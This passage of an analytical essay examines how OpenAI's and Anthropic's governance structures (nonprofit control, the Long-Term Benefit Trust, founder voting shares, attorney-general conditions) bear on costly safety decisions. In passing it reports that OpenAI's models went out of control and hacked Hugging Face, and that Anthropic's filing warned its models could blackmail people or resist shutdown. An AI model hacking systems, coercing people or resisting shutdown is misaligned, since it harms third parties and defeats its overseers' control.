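OpenAI's first backers, among them Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business, pledged $1 billion. OpenAI later said the donations came to about $130 million. Donors got no control unless they also sat on the board. By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power. Musk wanted to control a for-profit version or merge OpenAI into Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in early 2018.

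In March 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees. According to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Gad Weiss, first-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps, and press reports put the cap on Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion at 20 times. By 2024 Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion.

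On paper, the nonprofit gave up almost no control in exchange for this money. It owned the entity that managed the company, most of its directors held no equity, and Microsoft had no vote on its board. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers and former OpenAI employees that later campaigned against restructuring, quotes the company's operating agreement, under which the mission and charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In Hansmann's terms, the nonprofit was close to being an owner because it had control and a claim on whatever remained after the capped investors were paid, although its board members could not keep any of it themselves.

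Weiss doubts that the caps did much to make investors careful, because Microsoft wanted OpenAI's technology for its own products and could profit from selling OpenAI computing power, and no cap applied to either. Weiss also argues that limited upside makes investors more cautious about money, and so less willing to give up profit now for a larger payoff later, which is how they might see an investment in safety. This argument seems weaker. An investor already near the cap has little to gain from the race for trillions that OpenAI's founders said they feared, although hardly any investor was near a cap set at 100 times the original investment.

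The larger change in 2019 was that OpenAI now needed Microsoft's computers to train its models, and that its employees held stakes that would be worth more if the company grew.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They had a clear legal right to do this without consulting Microsoft, which learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

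Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire him, along with Brockman, who had resigned in protest, to run a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them all of jobs. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back, and only D'Angelo kept his seat among the four directors who had dismissed him.

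The employees had several reasons to sign. The board had told them very little, many admired Altman, and many had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Google employees had pushed their company in 2018 to give up revenue for the sake of a promise, whereas OpenAI's employees pushed to restore Altman, who had made their shares valuable, against a board whose legal duty was to the mission.

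Microsoft's offer made the letter a serious threat because seven hundred employees who moved there together might keep the colleagues and computers that an engineer quitting alone would lose. The board could then choose between Altman working under the nonprofit and the same people doing the same work at Microsoft without nonprofit control. Weiss treats this as a general problem for what he calls Alignment Stewards, outsiders with formal control and no financial stake. Whoever supplies the money, computers or expertise also has informal control, and even stewards who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise collapse. Giving in may well have been the responsible choice in November 2023. If so, the board's legal right to dismiss Altman gave it little power once the staff and Microsoft objected.

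The episode is weaker evidence about safety. A law firm reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, which announced in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or security. Toner has since accused Altman of misleading the board about the company's safety processes, and said that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. On either account, the board was not holding back a particular model when it dismissed him.

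### The plan to end nonprofit control

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring back to Altman's removal and return. Investors pushed for it more directly. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation, and Weiss cites a Reuters report that the deal depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. The next spring, the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion and reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

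The plan OpenAI published in December 2024 would have given these investors nearly everything they wanted. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. The nonprofit would hold a minority stake, which the press put at about $30 billion, and its only control over the company would be its votes as a shareholder. It would also hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

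Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop this, in a letter whose signatories included three Nobel laureates. In May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control, though the profit caps would go. The group objected in a second letter that nobody had defined "control". It argued that even if the nonprofit chose the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), they would still have to balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. It added that in more than a decade of PBC law there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a company's public benefit.

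OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The Foundation received 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got about 27 per cent. The Foundation gave up its direct management of the business, its right to profits above the caps, and the old commitment that it would govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. In return, OpenAI could raise money by selling ordinary stock and begin preparing for a listing.

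### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage because a nonprofit's assets must remain dedicated to its purpose. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and holds its charitable assets in California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that under state law the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity". This is the closest any of these companies comes to representing the people an AI accident might hurt. Jennings reviewed the plan for over a year with her own lawyers and financial adviser. She and California's Rob Bonta then agreed not to object, subject to conditions.

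The California Department of Justice (2025) set out its conditions in a memorandum it signed with OpenAI. Three of them directly concern costly safety promises.

| Condition | What it provides | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | Only the Foundation appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation's board can give up the special shares that carry this right |
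| Duty on safety | In safety and security decisions, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money | The Foundation must approve any amendment in writing |
| Halting a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | The Foundation's board can alter the committee's authority after telling the attorney general |

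OpenAI's safety duty is unusual because directors of other PBCs must also weigh profit. Weiss argues that special legal forms add little because ordinary company law already protects careful directors. That is right about what directors may do, but the OpenAI clause also requires them to leave profit out of safety decisions.

The clause applies only to decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) criticizes the clause for not explicitly covering lobbying. The same criticism could be made about prices, sales targets and the date of a stock-market listing, all of which affect how fast the company wants to release models. The group also notes that OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that defines the committee's powers.

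Another promise survived in a weaker form. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. Few safety promises would cost a company more to keep. The attorneys general required the PBC to adopt the charter as its guiding principles, but the promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it therefore doesn't legally bind the company.

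### Who can enforce the conditions

Bonta can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco over the memorandum, which ends only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a reduction in its own rights. He would still have to persuade a judge to block any of these changes.

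In September 2025, during their review, both officials wrote to OpenAI's board about the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, each after long conversations with ChatGPT, and told it that its safeguards had not worked. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation in April 2026, but it concerns ChatGPT's alleged part in a shooting, not who controls the company.

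An attorney general is an imperfect guardian, though, because he has other priorities. The memorandum's opening paragraphs praise OpenAI for bringing California thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year. Its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this commitment alongside safety among the gains. An official who has to win elections in California may hesitate to force an expensive shutdown on one of the state's largest employers.

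Donors have even less power to enforce a nonprofit's promises. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, arguing that they had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. By then he owned a competitor, xAI, so he also had commercial reasons to sue. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict left the 2025 structure in place without settling whether the founders had broken their promise. The contract-failure argument depends on the legal form protecting donors who cannot monitor a nonprofit themselves, but even Musk, who had sat on the board and could afford the best lawyers, got no ruling on his complaint.

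### Two boards, nearly the same people

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board did impose its judgement in November 2023, but the directors who tried this lost their seats, which is stronger evidence for his conclusion than the reason he gave.

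Most of the criticism concerns the overlap between the boards. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the PBC's board. The conditions required a second director without a seat on the PBC's board within a year. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, the Foundation met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline, so two of its eleven directors now sit only on its own board. Under the memorandum, one "current" Foundation director would serve only there, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the PBC's. The Foundation appointed a newcomer instead. Delaware's version requires only two such directors, which the Foundation clearly has.

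For decisions about safety, the overlap between the boards matters less in law than it first appears, because a director owes the same duty to the mission on either board. It matters a good deal for the power to remove directors, because if the PBC's board neglected safety, nine of the eleven people deciding whether to remove its members would be judging themselves. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the Not For Private Gain letters, raised this objection in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. He also called the duty on safety and the power to halt releases silver linings, and another former employee, Todor Markov, thought the outcome was better than he had expected.

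Weiss raises a different worry, that people with no stake in a company also know less about it. Founders and engineers understand the models, while outside directors see what management shows them. A committee of part-time directors depends on company staff to find out whether a model is dangerous, which is why the campaigners wanted it to have its own full-time staff and outside experts. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the report is right, the committee still has its veto but has lost some of the people who could tell it when a veto was needed.

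Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, is the best answer so far to the complaint about expertise. He helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, left in 2021, and founded a research centre that worked on testing whether models could threaten people. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also wrote that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify from outside. His appointment is hard to dismiss as symbolic, but he has only one of the board's eleven votes.

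The Foundation's own finances give it fairly good reasons to be careful. In the earlier example, a three-month delay left the company's owners $300 million worse off and was worth $1 billion to the public. With 26 per cent of the shares, the Foundation would bear $78 million of that loss. Its directors could not have kept that money for themselves, and the people they are supposed to serve would gain almost thirteen times as much. But the Foundation now has $167 billion to protect (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026), and directors who want to cure diseases with that money might feel its loss more sharply than an accident that may never happen. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it additional shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From the valuation at the restructuring, that would make the company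 worth about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain fears that the warrant could lead the safety committee to favour speed.

### Five questions for OpenAI

Microsoft, SoftBank and other investors supplied the capital. They cannot appoint directors, but they got rid of the profit caps and the nonprofit's day-to-day management of the business. A stock-market listing would also make it easier for them to sell their shares, and OpenAI filed confidentially for one on 8 June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The company still needs more money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that in September it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Too few investors were interested, and it is now seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

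The Foundation's board can replace the company's directors, who can replace Altman, but anyone who tries will remember that the board fired him in 2023 and he returned within days. In July, two bankers joined OpenAI's boards, David Vélez of the Brazilian bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). They may be good at overseeing managers, and they also know what investors expect from a newly listed company.

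OpenAI has faced several costly choices since the restructuring. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had gone out of control and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a new model, Astra, as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the safety committee has the final say on such releases, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

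OpenAI has made at least one small sacrifice for safety. Later in September it decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Developers have promised such delays but seldom carried them out in public. The delay probably cost OpenAI little, since the first Astra had come out only about three weeks earlier. Whether the Foundation's committee ordered the delay, approved it or merely heard about it does not appear to be public. If OpenAI's managers made the decision themselves, it is evidence of their caution but not of whether the Foundation would overrule them.

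OpenAI's delayed listing is harder to interpret. In *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Ma (2026) quotes Altman saying in September that the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and that this was an "ill-advised moment" to go public. In June, however, Dina (2026) had reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that he was considering the same delay to wait for a higher valuation. Both reasons may be true, but a delay that might also raise the price is weak evidence of a sacrifice for safety.

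The Foundation's board can undo the arrangement by surrendering its special shares, if it gives the attorney general notice. Nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company that those shares restrain. Other shareholders can weaken the arrangement without the Foundation's consent, because the PBC's certificate allows a two-thirds vote of shareholders to remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the Foundation held 26 per cent, removing directors against its wishes would have required about 90 per cent of the remaining votes. If new share issues reduced its stake to 15 per cent, it would require about 78 per cent. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but any director who hoped to stay would have to consider what investors wanted.

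## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and public shareholders

Anthropic's founders had worked under OpenAI's arrangement, in which a charity controlled the company. Dario Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in January 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no charity in charge, and it took investors' money from the start. In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, to elect some of its directors. The trustees have no share in the profits. Anthropic said they would elect a majority of the board within four years.

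When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also gave its founders a majority of the ordinary votes. Outside investors now bear most of the cost of any expensive safety decision but have almost no say in it. Many critics of investor ownership would want this arrangement, so the company is a useful test of whether taking control away from investors is enough to sustain costly safety commitments.

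### Five classes of stock

Anthropic described five classes of common stock, of which only Class A went on sale, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the board | None |
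| F | A company formed by seven founders (one share) | General matters, including the other directors, with 50.1 per cent of the vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | General matters, with at most 49.9 per cent of the vote between them | Yes |

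The founders' single share keeps its 50.1 per cent however much new stock Anthropic issues. Seven people decide how to vote it: the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann is not among them, though he has worked at Anthropic since it started and the company called him a co-founder in October. Each of the seven can name successors in a confidential ranked list.

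At Anthropic, control and the right to the profits are almost completely separate. The Trust controls the company but receives none of its profits. Amazon and Google have a claim on the profits without any votes. The seven founders are the closest to owners in Hansmann's sense. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares. These were worth about $20 billion per founder at the listing price, and the seven holdings together made up roughly 9 per cent of the company.

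The founders would therefore bear about 9 cents of each dollar of profit lost to a delay, less than Zuckerberg (14 cents), Musk (50) or Liang (67). They have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would bring the figure below 2 cents. That makes them better placed than the other three to accept a loss for the public's benefit. But a fifth of $20 billion is still $4 billion, and the charities they plan to support would also lose money in a delay, as the OpenAI Foundation would.

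### Who would win an argument

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that its founders want to sell and its trustees think is dangerous. The trustees can't order anyone to stop, because Anthropic's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They have to work through the directors they elect. If those directors agree with the trustees, they can outvote the founders' directors, tell management to hold the model back, and dismiss Amodei if he refuses. The founders can't vote out the trustees' directors, because only the Trust can remove them.

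The Trust's position is weaker if its own directors side with management. It would have to remove and replace them, which could take weeks, while a release takes a day. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post (loops, 2026), the company must warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That gives trustees some time, though an ordinary product launch may not require a warning.

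OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on this point, because its Foundation's safety committee can halt a release directly. Anthropic's directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do. On the other hand, none of Anthropic's trustees sits on the board that the Trust is meant to oversee, whereas nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board that the Foundation oversees.

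The Trust has also been slow to use its power. Before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats. Common shareholders elected the two Amodeis, preferred shareholders elected the investor Yasmin Razavi, and the Trust could fill the other four. It filled the last of those four in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In May another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, and by early October the Trust had not replaced him. For more than four months, its directors held three of the six occupied seats, and under the company's certificate of incorporation the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. This could happen again if another Trust-appointed director resigns and the listed company keeps the tie-break rule.

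The founders can also turn to employees for support. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI safety, concludes from a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. An earlier Reuters report, published by Business Standard as *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), described the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

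OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get Altman back in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff could achieve a similar result by voting. A vote is calmer than a walkout, and it could protect the company from foolish decisions by trustees. But it also means that the Trust can win a serious fight with the founders only if it persuades a good part of the staff.

Employees' votes are hard to predict. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they may hear of dangers before the trustees do. Class E stock has no claim on profits, but the employees who vote it are often paid partly in shares that have one. An engineer whose house and retirement depend on the share price has much the same reason to favour a release as any other investor. The founders also run the company that hires these employees, so over the years they can influence who votes.

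Outside shareholders regain influence when the founders disagree. Any four of the seven founders can decide how the founders' share votes, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders divide three to three on a merger, with one abstaining, and Class A holders favour it by 60 to 40, the founders' share also splits 60 to 40 and the merger passes.

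In any other dispute, outside shareholders lose. Anthropic warns in the filing that they generally can't affect a vote or an election "regardless of how they vote". Investors elected one director before the listing, but the founders and the Trust together can now elect the whole board.

Shareholders did gain easier access to the courts. Had Anthropic stayed private, stockholders would have needed 2 per cent of its shares, worth $30 billion at the listing valuation, to sue under Delaware's PBC law. Now that it is listed, they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares, which a pension fund or a charity could easily buy.

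The founders lose their share of control if fewer than three of the seven are left in their group for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time and the Trust to run it after them.

### Whether anyone can abolish the Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it mentioned a failsafe that allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not say how large the majority had to be. Critics objected that the Trust would offer little protection against investors if investors could override it.

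It is still unclear whether this rule has been removed. loops found nothing like it in the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic amended in September 2026. Under that certificate, converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock requires the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares. Any power to override the trustees must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. It had also not published its voting agreement, which may bind the Trust to choose directors in particular ways. Companies usually have to disclose such agreements when they list, and loops expected that Anthropic might.

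The founders' new share makes the old failsafe much less useful to investors in any case. If it still exists, needs 75 per cent, and counts votes as an ordinary shareholder vote does, outside investors could never use it alone, because they have at most 49.9 per cent. If the founders added their 50.1 per cent, they would together need only about half of the Class A votes. The danger to the Trust was a coalition of investors before the listing, and is now the founders acting with the employees or the investors.

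The trustees answer to very few people. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Under the trust agreement as Anthropic's lawyers originally described it, the company could go to court to enforce the Trust's purpose, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither is likely to go to court over lax safety oversight by the trustees. California's attorney general monitors OpenAI's Foundation under an agreement, but no public official has a comparable agreement with Anthropic.

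### Selling shares without control

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, for trading on Nasdaq from the next day. The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The planned range had been $70 to $78, and a private funding round in May had valued the company at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

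The sum raised is less certain. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Prices Nasdaq IPO at $83 for $1.5T Valuation* (2026), an AI-written news item, gives about $68.5 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from companies that supply Anthropic's computing power. Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026) reports that the sale was bigger than SpaceX's, which raised $75 billion. The two accounts are consistent only if Dina counts the suppliers' purchases or the extra shares that banks usually have an option to buy.

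Anthropic's shares gave buyers no control, yet buyers paid more than the company had first asked. Hansmann's account suggests that it should be hard to get money from investors without giving them control, and DeepMind and OpenAI both found it hard. Anthropic was in a stronger bargaining position than either. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, so it could let a reluctant investor walk away.

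A small shareholder also loses very little by giving up a vote. Someone with a ten-thousandth of the company would not have decided any outcome, and can sell the shares on any trading day. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the founders' extra votes as a way to insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. Investors have accepted the same arrangement at Meta and SpaceX, where nobody promised to give up profits for the public's sake.

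The price is therefore poor evidence that investors have agreed to pay for safety, because they may not expect to have to. If they saw a one in ten chance that trustees or founders would some day halve the company's value by holding back a model, they would pay 5 per cent less, or $75 billion across the whole company. The final price was 19 per cent above the bottom of the planned range, so ordinary uncertainty about Anthropic's growth would hide a discount of that size. The share price and staff morale after the first expensive delay would be a better test.

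The suppliers' position is more awkward because Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power, own a large part of the company without votes, and compete with it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. If spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $22 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

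Anthropic would still owe those payments during a safety delay. Its $131 billion and the $68.5 billion from the offering would cover a little over two years of them with no revenue at all. A delay of three or six months looks affordable on those figures, but an open-ended halt to new models does not, because the company has ordered computers on the assumption that its revenue will keep growing quickly. The suppliers have no votes, but their contracts put more pressure on Anthropic to grow than its public shareholders can.

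### Refusing the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic and Google each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude, its AI model, except for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

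The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government had mainly used that label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. The designation threatened far more than the $200 million, because it gave defence contractors a reason to drop Claude too. Anthropic's executives told a court in March that it could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

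In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (*Anthropic IPO Preview*), but in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. A developer may now face punishment from its own government for keeping enough control over its models to enforce a safety promise.

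The refusal also brought benefits that offset some of its cost. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days, and many customers and recruits admired the refusal. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a CNBC report that revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, up about 1,200 per cent on the year before. Nobody can say how much higher it would have been with the government's business. But Amodei could not have counted on this response when he refused, and the threatened loss was large, so the refusal is better evidence of a developer accepting a serious cost than anything Google, xAI or OpenAI has done.

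We can learn little about the Trust from the refusal. Amodei made the decision and defended it in his own name, and no public account describes the trustees as involved. In February the Trust had not yet elected a majority of the board. The refusal stood because nobody could fire a chief executive who had just risked billions of dollars in revenue, or because nobody who could wanted to. The founders didn't have their special share yet, so ordinary investors were evidently willing to tolerate the loss.

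### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it was unusually good at hacking, and declined to sell it to the public. Selected organizations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. About nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

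Anthropic exaggerated the danger little, if at all. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less evidence of a practical gain in discovering them.

It is harder to show that the restriction cost Anthropic money. It covered most of the second quarter, and Rijo reports that Anthropic made a profit of $974 million in that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss came from $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice. A company that has to rent computing power in such a hurry has more demand than it can serve, so Anthropic may not have been able to offer a large new model to millions of people in April anyway. Giving banks and software makers first access also won it goodwill among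 the businesses it wants as customers. These circumstances would have made the restriction inexpensive, perhaps even profitable.

Executives made this decision too. Under Anthropic's safety rules, the chief executive and another executive, the responsible scaling officer, decide whether to release a model, then inform the board and the Trust. The trustees may have encouraged the restriction in private, but they had no disagreement to settle. The Trust would have faced a harder test if the founders had wanted to sell Mythos at once.

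### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy tied each new level of model ability to a level of safeguards. If abilities exceeded safeguards, the policy, as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". The essay also reports a long-standing critic's claim that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses.

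In February 2026, the same week Amodei refused the Pentagon, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of the seven founders, told *Time* that Anthropic would help no one by stopping training while competitors went ahead. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised regular public reports on risk and kept a narrower promise to delay, which applied only when Anthropic was in the lead and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

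Kaplan makes a serious argument that if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, a less careful one may cause the same accident. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and had fewer resources to survive a pause. The biggest change since then was in the cost of keeping the promise. If a pause cost 1 per cent of the company's value, it would have cost Anthropic $40 million in September 2023 and $3.8 billion in February 2026, when investors had just valued the company at $380 billion. As in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the temptation to give up a restraint may have grown with the value of the product, though Anthropic kept its legal form.

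The Trust had a small part in the revision. Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. The trustees could advise against the revision but could not veto it, and any who did advise against it did so privately. Anthropic's executives and directors could therefore release the company from its commitment to pause, and they did so before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. The public never learned whether it would have paused.

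Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the new policy and giving its reasons, so that anyone who had relied on the old one could see that it was gone. xAI, by contrast, kept quiet about dropping its benefit status. Openness makes a broken promise less damaging, but it doesn't prevent a company from breaking another.

### The company's case and its critics

Anthropic defends its structure by appealing to its mission. Its directors must weigh the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, financially disinterested trustees elect most of them, and the founders' votes keep short-term investors from interfering. Wise quotes the company's belief that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". There is some evidence for this view. People with that mission in mind turned down the Pentagon at great risk, and they might not have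 dared to under an ordinary board of investors.

The argument depends heavily on seven individuals. A founder who gives away most of his shares has less to gain from breaking a promise, but he may still want to win, or believe that only his company can be trusted with a dangerous technology. Removing investors' votes changes neither motive. The Trust is meant to guard against both, but as far as the public knows, it has not yet overruled the founders.

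Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust is suited to the job, calling it a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its membership supports his view. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the think tank CNAS, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty in October. The members are able people, and Bernanke has experience making unpopular decisions under pressure, but none has made a career of studying how AI models go wrong. Paul Christiano, who has made that his career, was one of the Trust's first members and now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation.

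Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The company does warn investors about catastrophic and existential risks, and The Register, in a report that Tsai quotes, lists warnings that its models could blackmail people or resist being shut down. But Mowshowitz wanted a plain statement that Anthropic might give up a lot of money to prevent such harms, and the filing was the natural place for one. Investors who buy after such a warning have little ground for complaint when the company acts on it, so a founder who wants the freedom to make a costly decision later would be wise to say so before selling shares.

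His most worrying observation is that Anthropic, as he reads its business plan, intends to have its AI systems build their successors (recursive self-improvement) and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not. He thinks it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide agreement. If he is right, the founders have already described slowing down alone, probably the most expensive safety decision they will face, as something the company could not survive.

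On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the February change to Anthropic's policy. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

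The signers include people who want AI development to go faster and people who want it to stop, so they are unlikely to share a single complaint. The charge of inconsistency is fair, since Anthropic says that self-improving AI is dangerous and plans to build it. But this doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, which have similar plans and have mostly given up less. The statement evidently didn't deter the buyers who paid $83 a share that day. They may have disagreed with it, or agreed and expected to make money anyway.

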